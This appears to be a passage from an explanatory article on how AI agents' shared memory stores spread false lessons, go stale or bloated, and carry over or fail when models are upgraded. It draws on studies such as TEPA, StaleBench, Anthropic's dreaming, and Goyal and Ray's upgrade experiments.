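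Suppose nobody can notice the problem until an audit after 250 working days. By then, the two agents with separate notes will have spoiled 500 claims, while the agents with the shared store will have spoiled about 43,000 on average. Sharing is therefore much safer for mistakes the finance system rejects than for those it accepts, such as entering the wrong project's code.

### Safeguards and their costs

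The simplest way to limit the damage is to limit how many agents read a lesson. If the 200 agents belong to ten teams with separate stores, a false rule in one store spoils 20 claims a day. But each team then has to discover every true lesson for itself. *Always-On Agents* recommends that a write to shared memory should never silently widen the group that can use it. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, for example, a company can make its organisation-wide store read-only and let agents write only to the stores of individual users. Someone then has to decide which lessons to share more widely.

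Reviewing lessons before sharing them takes a lot of time. IBM's agent wrote about two lessons per run. At that rate, 200 agents each doing 20 tasks a day would write 8,000 lessons a day, and reviewing each for one minute would take 133 hours. Merging duplicates would leave fewer to review. A model could review the lessons more cheaply, but in Li, Wang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 accepted nearly half of the false claims and rejected more than half of the true ones.

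A record of where each lesson came from helps people trace an error and see whether five agreeing notes came from the same mistake. Anthropic logs which agent wrote each memory and in which session. Agents can't always supply this information themselves. Qwen's agents, for example, never declared that they had relied on a shared claim. XferAgent instead links each new lesson to every shared lesson that was in the context window at the time. This records more of the connections, but it includes lessons the agent ignored, so tracing an error takes longer.

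A company can also try a new lesson on a few agents first. Suppose that ten agents use the false cost-code rule and that 10% of their claims normally fail. They file 200 claims a day, of which about 20 would fail anyway, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200\times0.1\times0.9}\approx4.2$$

The rule adds about nine failures a day, since one of the ten claims it spoils would have failed anyway. A five-day trial should make this obvious, as long as the failures are visible. If the rule applied to only 0.5% of claims, the extra failures would take about 90 working days to reach two standard deviations. In the meantime, the other 190 agents would go without every true lesson still on trial.

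Once someone finds a false lesson, they can roll the store back to a version from before it was added, but this also removes every good lesson added since then. Deleting only the false entry keeps the good lessons but leaves any lessons that other agents based on the false one. Neither method corrects work already done, so if the 200 agents followed the cost-code rule for five working days, someone still has to find and correct 1,000 claims.

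## Outdated, excessive and contradictory notes, and when to forget them

A company's memory store can become unreliable even if every false lesson is caught before it spreads. Correct notes go out of date, useful ones pile up until they hinder more than they help, and two sensible instructions can contradict each other. Researchers have studied these problems less than how to fill the store. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) quotes a survey of 435 papers that found more work on gathering and retrieving memories than on controlling or discarding them.

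### A test for each fault

The expense agent noted that Research cost codes are in the budget spreadsheet. Suppose in April the finance department moves the codes to a menu on the claim form and stops updating the spreadsheet. The note is now outdated, but the spreadsheet still opens and contains codes, so the agent gets no warning. To find out whether a note is outdated, someone has to go back to what it describes and check whether the agent would write the same note today.

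A store can also hold too many notes even if they are all true. After a year the expense agent might have 600, including one for every hotel whose receipts omit the date. Checking the notes one by one would not reveal the excess, but the company could rerun a sample of claims with some of the notes left out. If the results are just as good, the agent was reading notes it did not need. The sample has to include rare kinds of claim, or notes that help once a year will look useless.

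Two notes contradict each other if there is an expense claim on which the agent could not follow both. For example, the agent might have one note to enter foreign receipts in the original currency and another to convert them to dollars first. Any foreign receipt would reveal this conflict, but someone still has to find out why the notes differ. One may be newer, or one may be wrong. Both may also be right, if the first applies to purchases on a company card and the second to cash purchases, and then the missing condition should be added to each note.

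Outdated notes often contradict their replacements, but a search for contradictions will miss an outdated note that has no replacement yet. If no agent has come across the new menu, for example, nothing in the store contradicts the spreadsheet note.

### When old notes are worse than none

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a method that an agent remembers stops working. The agent chose a tool for each task, and a hidden rule determined which tool would work. Each of the 50 repetitions had 160 tasks in four equal phases. The rule held steady in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, reversed completely in the third, and returned to its original form in the fourth. A fixed program, rather than a language model, acted on the notes, so any difference in the scores came from how the memory worked.

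| What the agent did with its notes | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Had no memory | 30.9% |
| Kept every note in use (append-only memory) | 21.0% |
| Replaced a note after each new success | 21.0% |
| Cleared its memory after detecting a failure | 79.6% |
| Withdrew individual notes that recent results contradicted (TEPA) | 95.0% |

With append-only memory, the agent kept following notes that had been right before the reversal, and it did worse than an agent with no memory. Letting new notes replace old ones didn't help, because the agent recorded only successes. When it followed an old note and failed, it wrote nothing, so the old note stayed.

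TEPA files each note under a key that describes the situation, such as the type of task and file, and counts the results that support or contradict the note. As with Nakayashiki's tools, it estimates the note's reliability, q, as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of supporting results and n is the total number of results.

TEPA withdraws a note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. A note with 20 successes would need 49 failures to fall that low, so TEPA also withdraws a note when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, once it has at least three results. The agent scored 95% over the 40 tasks of the reversal, so it failed about twice before it switched. TEPA archives withdrawn notes and can bring an old method back if it starts working again.

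Another version received advance notice of each change and cleared its whole memory at that point. It scored only 81.2%, partly because it had to start again with a weak program for choosing tools. The results were nearly the same when the tools opened real files: 20.3% with append-only memory, 29.8% with none, and 95.0% with TEPA.

These conditions suited TEPA. The keys were always correct, and a language model might have tried another tool after the first one failed. The 21% therefore shows how much harm blindly following old notes can do, and most agents would probably suffer less. TEPA still did fairly well when Zhou and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the keys, scoring 77.7%.

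DeepSeek-V4-Flash also answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 89.0% both with TEPA and when the newest fact simply replaced the old one, but 58.3% when every version stayed in use. In a small test with a much longer history, TEPA got no questions right and append-only memory got 35%. In a test on users' changing preferences, the best version of TEPA did no better overall than an agent with no memory. The current session already contained the new preferences, so memory had little to add.

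### A model with 413 files and a model with ten

Anthropic let two of its models play *Pokémon Red*, each with a folder for notes, and compared the folders after about 10,000 steps. 机器之心 reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge, the game's mark of progress. Claude Fable 5 had ten files, nine of them in two folders, and had earned four badges. Sonnet 3.7's notes totaled about 978,000 characters and Fable 5's about 43,400, according to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026).

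Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These notes went out of date as the game changed, and maintaining them took up more and more of the model's time. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "main" memory folder. It took no action in the game over the next 17 steps, in which it created six files and deleted nine.

Fable 5 left out anything the screen showed on every turn, such as the player's money and position. It kept current goals, routes and rules it had worked out. For example, after failing seven times to catch one of the easiest Pokémon, it changed the timing of its button presses, caught it, and recorded the change as a rule. One catch after seven failures could easily be luck, so even this much smaller store may have contained a superstition like the polite comment on an expense claim.

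The comparison doesn't show that fewer notes caused the better result. Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model, and it might have won more badges even without notes. Anthropic could separate the two effects by giving each model the other's folder. The 17 idle steps are better evidence that excessive notes do harm, because the agent spent them managing its notes instead of working on its task.

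IBM's AppWorld experiment avoids this problem because the model stayed the same. Jayaram and colleagues found that DeepSeek's full set of 191 guidelines raised token use per task by 78%, while the 47 recurring ones alone raised it by 27%. Based on the scores, those 47 added about 7,000 tokens per task for each percentage point of improvement, and the other 144 added about 21,000. Whether the 144 are excessive depends on how serious a failed task is.

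### Six policies for forgetting

A company can delete notes, replace them or stop showing them to the agent, and it has to choose what triggers this. The examples here all concern the expense agent.

| Policy | A case it handles | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry by age | "The claims office is closed until Monday" | A tax rule from five years ago that still applies |
| Expiry by disuse | A workaround for a form that no longer exists | The rule for closing the accounts, which comes up once a year |
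| Replacement by the newest value | The meal allowance rises from $40 to $50 | A one-week exception for a conference replaces the normal allowance |
| Checking at the moment of use | A shared folder moves, and the agent finds the old location empty | A manager's spoken instruction, which the agent can't look up |
| Scoring by outcome | An upload service stops working | A code for the wrong project, which the finance system accepts |
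| Offline consolidation | Three overlapping notes about hotel receipts | A form that changed after the last run on record |

A note's age is a poor guide to when to forget it, unless the writer knows when the fact will stop being true. On Zhou and colleagues' questions about changed facts, prioritizing recent memories scored 51.0%, lower than keeping every version in use.

Expiry by disuse is more sensible, but it works against lessons that are rare and important. GitHub deletes a Copilot fact after 28 days without use. If a situation arises at random about once a year, the chance that it does not come up in a given 28 days is

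$$e^{-28/365}\approx 0.93$$

so the note would usually be gone before anyone needed it again. Deleting it would save very little. Suppose that the note is 50 tokens long and the agent rereads it on each of 20 steps in 20 claims a day. Over 250 working days that makes five million tokens, or $10 at a price of $2 per million. A single late-filing penalty could cost far more. The company could avoid most of the $10 as well by moving the note to a file that the agent opens only when it closes the accounts. Lorica advises storing what is hard to rediscover, and the same test would help in deciding what to delete.

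Replacing an old value with the newest one works only if the system recognises that the two notes concern the same fact. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, collected 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rode for, and stored each version as a separate statement. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, a search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. Statements about a cyclist's past and present teams all name the same cyclist, so they match the question about equally well.

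Reordering the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version was still in the results, and one of the two models that read them answered less accurately than with the original order. Murshed also compared two methods that always put the same statement first and differed only in what followed. Without dates on the statements, the models' accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 and 65.6 points. A system should therefore remove outdated versions from what the model reads, or at least show their dates.

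Overwriting the old version avoids this confusion, but only if the system recognises the new statement as an update. When every statement used a person's full name, a system that matched names exactly put the current fact first 97.2% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 16.9%. Matching names by similar spelling raised it to 71.4%, and keeping every statement while applying the same matching to the question gave 83.1%. An expense agent that wrote "Research" in one note and "R&D" in another would have the same problem.

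A gentler approach is to keep an old fact but mark it as invalid, so that mistakes can be reversed. But the search step has to take the mark into account. Graphiti, one of the memory systems that Murshed tested, marks outdated facts when it stores new ones, but its default search ignores the marks.

Checking a note just before the agent uses it can catch changes that no other note records. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that remember the layout of a space containing deadly squares. In the main test with GPT-4o, agents that trusted outdated memories succeeded 14.4% of the time and died 74.4% of the time, while agents with no memory succeeded 28.8% of the time and died 28.0%. Filtering out the outdated entries before the agent read them raised success by 18 to 24 points. That filter had access to the correct answers, but a trained filter did almost as well. With Claude and Qwen, agents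 with no memory were still about as safe as agents with filtered notes, or safer, so a check can remove most of the harm without making the notes worth keeping.

Scoring notes by outcome, as TEPA does, needs no source to check against, but bad luck can make it drop a good note. Suppose that a system withdraws any note with no more than one success in its last three uses. For a tool that works 80% of the time, the chance of this in any three uses is

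$$3\times0.8\times0.2^2+0.2^3\approx0.10$$

The agent would soon abandon a good tool. Zhou and colleagues' simulation could not show how often TEPA makes this mistake, because the simulated outcomes did not vary by chance.

### How Anthropic's dreaming works

Offline consolidation reviews many notes together, usually while the agents are idle. In March, Sawers (2026) reported in *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory* that Anthropic was testing "auto dream", a feature that tidies Claude Code's notes. In May, Anthropic announced dreaming for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The talk *memory and dreaming for self learning agents* gives two reasons for dreaming. Memory stores were going stale, and agents missed lessons that others had already learned because each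 agent saw only its own part of the work.

The process has roughly these steps:

1. While Claude works, the system saves a transcript of each session, and Claude writes notes on whatever seems important at the time.
2. Between sessions, separate agents read a batch of transcripts along with the existing notes.
3. They compare the notes with the transcripts and correct mistakes, as with the wrong location for the building near Mt. Moon.
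4. They merge duplicates and remove outdated entries. Where notes conflict, they keep the most recent value.
5. They gather related notes into linked pages, so that a later session can find its way from one to another.
6. They choose a small amount of text for the scaffold to load at the start of every session. They move details out of it into other files and leave links.
7. The next session starts with the revised notes.

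ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026) says the reviewing agents propose improvements, which would let a company approve them first. Dreaming can also organise the notes around a particular goal, according to 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026). When Anthropic used it on contracts, for instance, Claude studied its failures and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki to emphasise contract terms.

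Dreaming checks notes against transcripts, so it can't catch a change that no agent has encountered yet. If nobody in Research has made a claim since April, every transcript still supports the note about the budget spreadsheet. The agent could discover the change by checking the finance department's current guidance when the next claim arrives, and dreaming could then correct the note for later runs. Like overwriting, keeping the most recent value can preserve a temporary exception or a mistake.

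Dreaming takes a lot of computation. The company wiki that Anthropic built over 128 sessions drew on about 350,000 files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought. 机器之心 reports that adding the wiki to search saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If the agents read every file once, it would take 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as they read. They may have read much less, and the answers also improved, but a company that asks only a few questions would struggle to justify the computation.

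Dreaming can create the excess notes it is supposed to remove. In one legal task, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 KB into a 68-page, 203 KB wiki, so reading the originals would have been quicker. Rewriting too aggressively risks losing useful detail, the context collapse that ACE is designed to avoid.

### How fast companies forget

Companies lose knowledge without choosing to. Economists who study this often treat past production as experience and write a company's stock of knowledge as

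$$K(t)=\lambda K(t-1)+q(t-1)$$

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the start of period t, q(t−1) is what the company produced in the previous period, and λ is the share of knowledge that survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, the company forgets nothing and its knowledge equals its total past production. Researchers estimate λ by measuring how much recent production reduces costs or labour compared with older production.

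Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) did this for American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) studied pizza franchises, and Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the TriStar airliner. The last column of the table shows how much of the original stock would remain after a year with no production.

| Study | Work | λ | Left after a year |
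|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | About 0.75 a month | 3% |
| Darr, Argote and Epple | Pizza | 0.83 a week | Less than 0.01% |
| Benkard | Airliners | About 0.96 a month | 61% |

Forgetting also limits how much a company can accumulate while it is busy. If production is steady, the stock levels off at

$$K=\frac{q}{1-\lambda}$$

which is four months' production for the shipyards, about six weeks' for the pizza shops and 25 months' for Lockheed. After that, the company loses knowledge as fast as it gains it.

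These estimates include the effects of staff departures, team breakups and product changes as well as forgetting, and any of these can make past production a less useful guide to the present. An AI memory store loses nothing when people leave or teams break up. Its λ is 1 until someone deletes something, so it can keep the rule for closing the accounts long after every clerk who knew it has left. But it also keeps the note about the old spreadsheet, whereas clerks who use the new menu every day would gradually stop thinking about the spreadsheet. NASA's lessons database had a similar problem with unreviewed old entries.

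A company has little control over what its staff forget, but it can choose how quickly each kind of agent-written note expires. For example, it might have agents recheck a file's location every month but keep the reason for a past decision until someone shows that it no longer applies.

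## What happens to memories when the model is upgraded

A note can also become less useful because a different model is reading it. A memory store may build up over years, but a company may change models much sooner, whether to get better results, to cut costs, or because the developer has retired the old one. The new model then usually gets notes that another model wrote for its own use. The notes are easy to move. Anthropic, for example, stores agents' memories as files that companies can export.

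Some notes state facts about the workplace. "Research claims need a cost code" describes the finance system, so it should help any model that files expenses. Other notes are workarounds for the old model's weaknesses. If that model lost track of long claims, it might have written "Enter receipts ten at a time". This rule would only slow down a new model that can handle 300 receipts at once.

The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. The ten-receipt rule could equally reflect a limit in the finance system. Unless the note includes the reason for the rule, the new model can't determine whether the rule is safe to ignore.

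The store may also have a search index made of embeddings. A separate embedding model produces these, so a company can change its main model and keep the index. If it changes the embedding model, it has to rebuild the index.

### Two models with each other's notes

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured what happens when one model inherits another's memory store. They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about plain facts, changes over time, contradictions and links between facts. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training.

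The two models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each turned every history into notes of up to 128 KB, and also into records with fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a value. Both models then answered the questions from both sets.

| What the model read | Llama, own store | Llama, Qwen's store | Qwen, own store | Qwen, Llama's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
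| Records with fixed fields | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

To measure how well memory survives a move from model A to model B, Goyal and Ray divide B's accuracy with A's store by its accuracy with its own:

$$\text{retained}(A\to B)=\frac{\text{accuracy of } B \text{ with } A\text{'s store}}{\text{accuracy of } B \text{ with its own store}}$$

For notes, this is about 0.72 when Qwen inherits from Llama and 1.26 when Llama inherits from Qwen. Changing models causes a large loss in one direction and a large gain in the other, so the average, which is close to 1, would wrongly suggest that the change makes no difference.

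If a company replaced Llama with Qwen but kept Llama's notes, accuracy would fall from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen was 91% correct when reading the full transcripts and Llama was 71% correct. The quality of the notes mattered more than the model reading them. In an earlier trial with a larger limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence in about 143 KB, while Llama's kept 64.5% in about 159 KB.

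The records with fixed fields carried over almost perfectly because the models only had to fill in values. However, Goyal and Ray had designed the fields around the events in these histories, and no one can design fields for everything an agent might learn at work.

### Losses in writing, retrieval and reading

To find out where information was lost, Goyal and Ray first gave the models the exact stored items that contained the answer. Any improvement showed how much retrieval had lost. They then supplied the original event, and the further improvement showed how much the writer had lost. They counted the remaining errors as reading losses, although some may reflect hard questions.

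The table shows the losses in percentage points, averaged over both models. The store in the second row kept the original text in pieces and retrieved eight of them for each question.

| Store | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Lost in reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 46.7 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 58.4 |
| Searchable transcript | 0.5 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 45.0 |

When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, accuracy fell by about a point, so unfamiliar phrasing does not seem to have been the problem. Llama left out exact codes in 46% of its rewrites of Qwen's notes.

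Jay's plan, in which a new model starts by condensing the notes it inherits, could fail. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes until the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. When the model rewrote the notes without the original history, it missed that target for all 48 histories in both directions. Llama missed it even though, before rewriting Qwen's notes, it had done better with them than with its own.

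With the original history, Qwen reached the target for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of $0.76. Llama reached it for none because it hit its output limit every time. Keeping the transcripts therefore makes repair possible if the new model can process them.

The danger for an expense agent may be smaller than the study suggests. The study's questions required exact recall of many random codes, whereas a typical lesson is a single sentence with less detail to lose. The two models were also small, similar in size and from different developers, so switching between them was more like changing suppliers than upgrading.

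### Rebuilding the search index

Goyal and Ray also replaced an embedding model with its next version. The language models answered 42.6% of questions correctly with the old index and 54.5% with a fully rebuilt one. Rebuilding half of the index raised accuracy to 47.5%, which gave only about 40% of the gain from a full rebuild.

Both versions of the embedding model represent a text as 1,024 numbers, but the numbers mean different things. A search that compares new embeddings with old ones still returns results without an error, so a company could leave the rebuild half done without noticing. The full rebuild cost about a cent per history. Goyal and Ray recommend building the new index separately and switching to it only when it is complete.

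### Playbooks on other models and tasks

Following a procedure is harder to score than recalling a fact. Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied procedures in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* They had a model attempt a set of tasks repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 then read its failures and mixed results and wrote a playbook of about 300 to 700 words. The researchers checked the playbook on the original model's tasks, then gave it unchanged to other models or used it for other work.

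On simulated household chores, the playbooks generally helped, and larger models gained most. At temperature zero, playbooks drawn from Qwen2.5 models' runs raised Qwen3-32B's success rate by 11 to 24 percentage points. In one task, an agent without a playbook spent most of its steps opening drawers, reached the soap on the countertop at step 26 and picked up a cloth instead. With a playbook's advice to search open surfaces first, the agent went straight to the soap. That advice describes where things are in the simulated houses, which may explain why it helped several models.

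A small change in settings could also make the same playbook harmful. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose runs it came from, by 6.9 points at temperature zero but lowered it by 16.0 points at 0.3, where the model chooses its words a little more randomly. The larger models benefited at both settings.

Results were much weaker on τ²-bench, a newer version of the τ-bench test of customer service. Lin and colleagues tried 135 combinations of playbook, model and business. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven would look significant by chance. After a strict correction, only one effect was still significant, a gain of 9.7 points. On average, a playbook helped 1.7 points more in the business it came from than in the others.

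One telecom playbook lowered a small model's success rate on airline tasks from 15.6% to 8.7%. In one of those tasks, a procedure for telecom complaints led the agent to send the customer an unnecessary certificate, and success fell from 62% to 12%. With generic advice of the same length, the overall rate was 14.4%, so the harm probably came from the playbook's content rather than its length.

A retail playbook that Lin and colleagues print in full mixes facts and workarounds. One rule, to check an order's status before changing it, is good practice for any agent in that shop. Another is to keep trying after a failed tool call and to transfer a customer to a person only if the customer asks. That rule probably compensates for a model that gave up too easily. A better model might know when to hand over a case, but the rule would stop it from doing so.

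A change in the size of the context window can also cause trouble. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, running with a 128,000-token window, a web research playbook based on runs with a 32,000-token window. Searches per question rose from 5.9 to 15.7, and the share of runs that repeated an identical search rose from 17.3% to 39.3%. The playbook's advice on budgets and when to stop may not have suited the larger window, but the researchers did not establish the cause. They also tried a playbook made for the new set-up, which raised total tool calls per question from 10.4 to 36.1 without a clear gain in accuracy.

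### A package that helped several newer models

In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success with a memory package called Recuris. They developed it from the failures of Doubao-2.0-Pro, which they describe as a mid-sized model, and then gave it unchanged to other models. The table shows success rates on τ²-bench, with four attempts at each task.

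| Model | Retail, alone | Retail, with package | Airline, alone | Airline, with package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-2.0-Pro | 58.1% | 81.4% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 76.1% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.4% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.5% | 78.3% | 86.5% | 85.0% |

Gemini's changes and Claude's one-point gain on airline tasks could be due to chance. On retail tasks, three smaller Qwen models gained two points or less. A model's score without the package did not predict how much it would benefit. Claude and Gemini started about a point apart on retail tasks, but Claude gained 15.6 points and Gemini gained 4.8.

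Besides notes, the package has a tracker that lists unfinished goals, checks that mark a goal as done only when a tool's result confirms it, and rules for when to show the agent a written skill. With Doubao on retail tasks, the written skills alone added 2.0 points, which could be chance, while the tracker without the skills added 23.9. The package's result is therefore weak evidence that written lessons carry over to better models.

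A workaround can remain useful after the model it was made for is replaced. Without the package, Doubao ended 42% of the retail conversations that required a change to the shop's records without making any change. With the package, this fell to 16%. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also fail to make required changes, the same package would help them.

The gains for these models may be somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues used 28 of the 114 retail tasks to develop the package. Failures on 16 of those tasks shaped the package, and they used the other 12 to screen changes to it. On the remaining 86 tasks, most versions of the package raised Doubao's score by 9 to 17 points.

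### Instructions that newer models no longer need

Developers have the same problem with the instructions they write themselves. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), scaffolds contain assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own, and these go out of date as models improve. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its more advanced models.

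Instructions about memory have followed this pattern. On Anthropic's database questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a reminder to read its notes, while Sonnet 5 mostly did not. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved considerably when Anthropic told them only that a memory folder was available, but the rule to record only failures hindered them.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic now simply tells its leading models to write a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth keeping, and otherwise to use their own judgement. The tests support explaining the purpose of memory to a capable model, but they don't show that every detailed instruction is harmful. Recording only failures may just be a bad rule, and the reminder that helped Sonnet 4.6 might be redundant rather than harmful for a newer model.

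Anthropic recommends starting with a minimal prompt on the best model available. A company could treat inherited notes the same way, by giving the new model the facts about the workplace and restoring a workaround only if the problem it addressed returns.

### How a person's memory keeps up with skill

People rarely need to clear out their notes like this. 机器之心 describes how the hippocampus quickly records experiences and replays some of them during sleep and quiet rest, which gradually makes them part of the knowledge stored in the neocortex. The memory and the ability to use it are in the same brain and change together. A new clerk might enter receipts ten at a time to avoid losing count, then take on bigger batches with practice and eventually forget the limit of ten.

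When a company upgrades an AI agent, it replaces the model all at once but leaves the notes unchanged. The closest human equivalent is a more capable clerk taking over a colleague's job and handover file. The new clerk may know more about accounting than the person who wrote the file but still not know why many of the rules are there. With agents, though, the company can run the old and new models on the same claims and compare the results, as long as the old model remains available.

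### Testing the store before an upgrade

A company can test inherited notes by running the new model on a sample of past tasks with three different stores:

1. The old store, exactly as the previous model left it.
2. An empty store.
3. A store that the new model has rebuilt from the original records.

Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. The same measures would work here. Cost matters because an inherited note can make the agent do far more work while barely changing its accuracy, as with the web-research playbook.

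Suppose the new model files 84% of expense claims correctly with an empty store, 88% with the old one and 93% with the rebuilt one. The old notes still help, but rebuilding them is worth the effort. If the model files only 80% correctly with the old store, the old notes are reducing its accuracy, and the company could remove the suspected workarounds and run the test again. If the model does as well with an empty store as with the other two, it may not need notes for this kind of work.

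Lin and colleagues made nearly the same comparison with Qwen2.5-14B on τ²-bench. The table shows the model's success rate with no playbook, with playbooks from a smaller and a larger model, and with a playbook based on its own runs.

| Business | No playbook | From the 7B model | From the 32B model | From its own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 21.3% | 37.5% | 23.1% | 33.1% |
| Retail | 54.6% | 56.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
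| Telecom | 56.3% | 59.4% | 62.2% | 58.4% |

Every playbook did better than none, but no source was best for all three businesses. The researchers treat these results as exploratory. The closest comparison to an upgrade is moving from the 7B model to the 14B model. In that case, the 7B model's playbook was slightly better than the 14B model's own for airlines and telecom, but clearly worse for retail.

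The sample has to be fairly large. In IBM's AppWorld tests, about 19% of tasks changed from success to failure or back between identical runs. If expense claims vary as much, the difference between two runs on n claims has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19}{n}}$$

so it takes about 300 claims for a gap of five percentage points to equal two standard deviations. Goyal and Ray tried a shortcut in which 20 questions stood in for the full set. The short test was off by about ten points on average, which is good enough to stop an obviously bad upgrade but not to approve one.

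A rebuilt store can also inherit the old model's weaknesses, because the records describe that model's work. If the new model reads about a long claim that went wrong, it may write down the ten-receipt rule again. It can avoid this by attempting some of the claims itself before writing the notes, and keeping a workaround only for mistakes it also makes.
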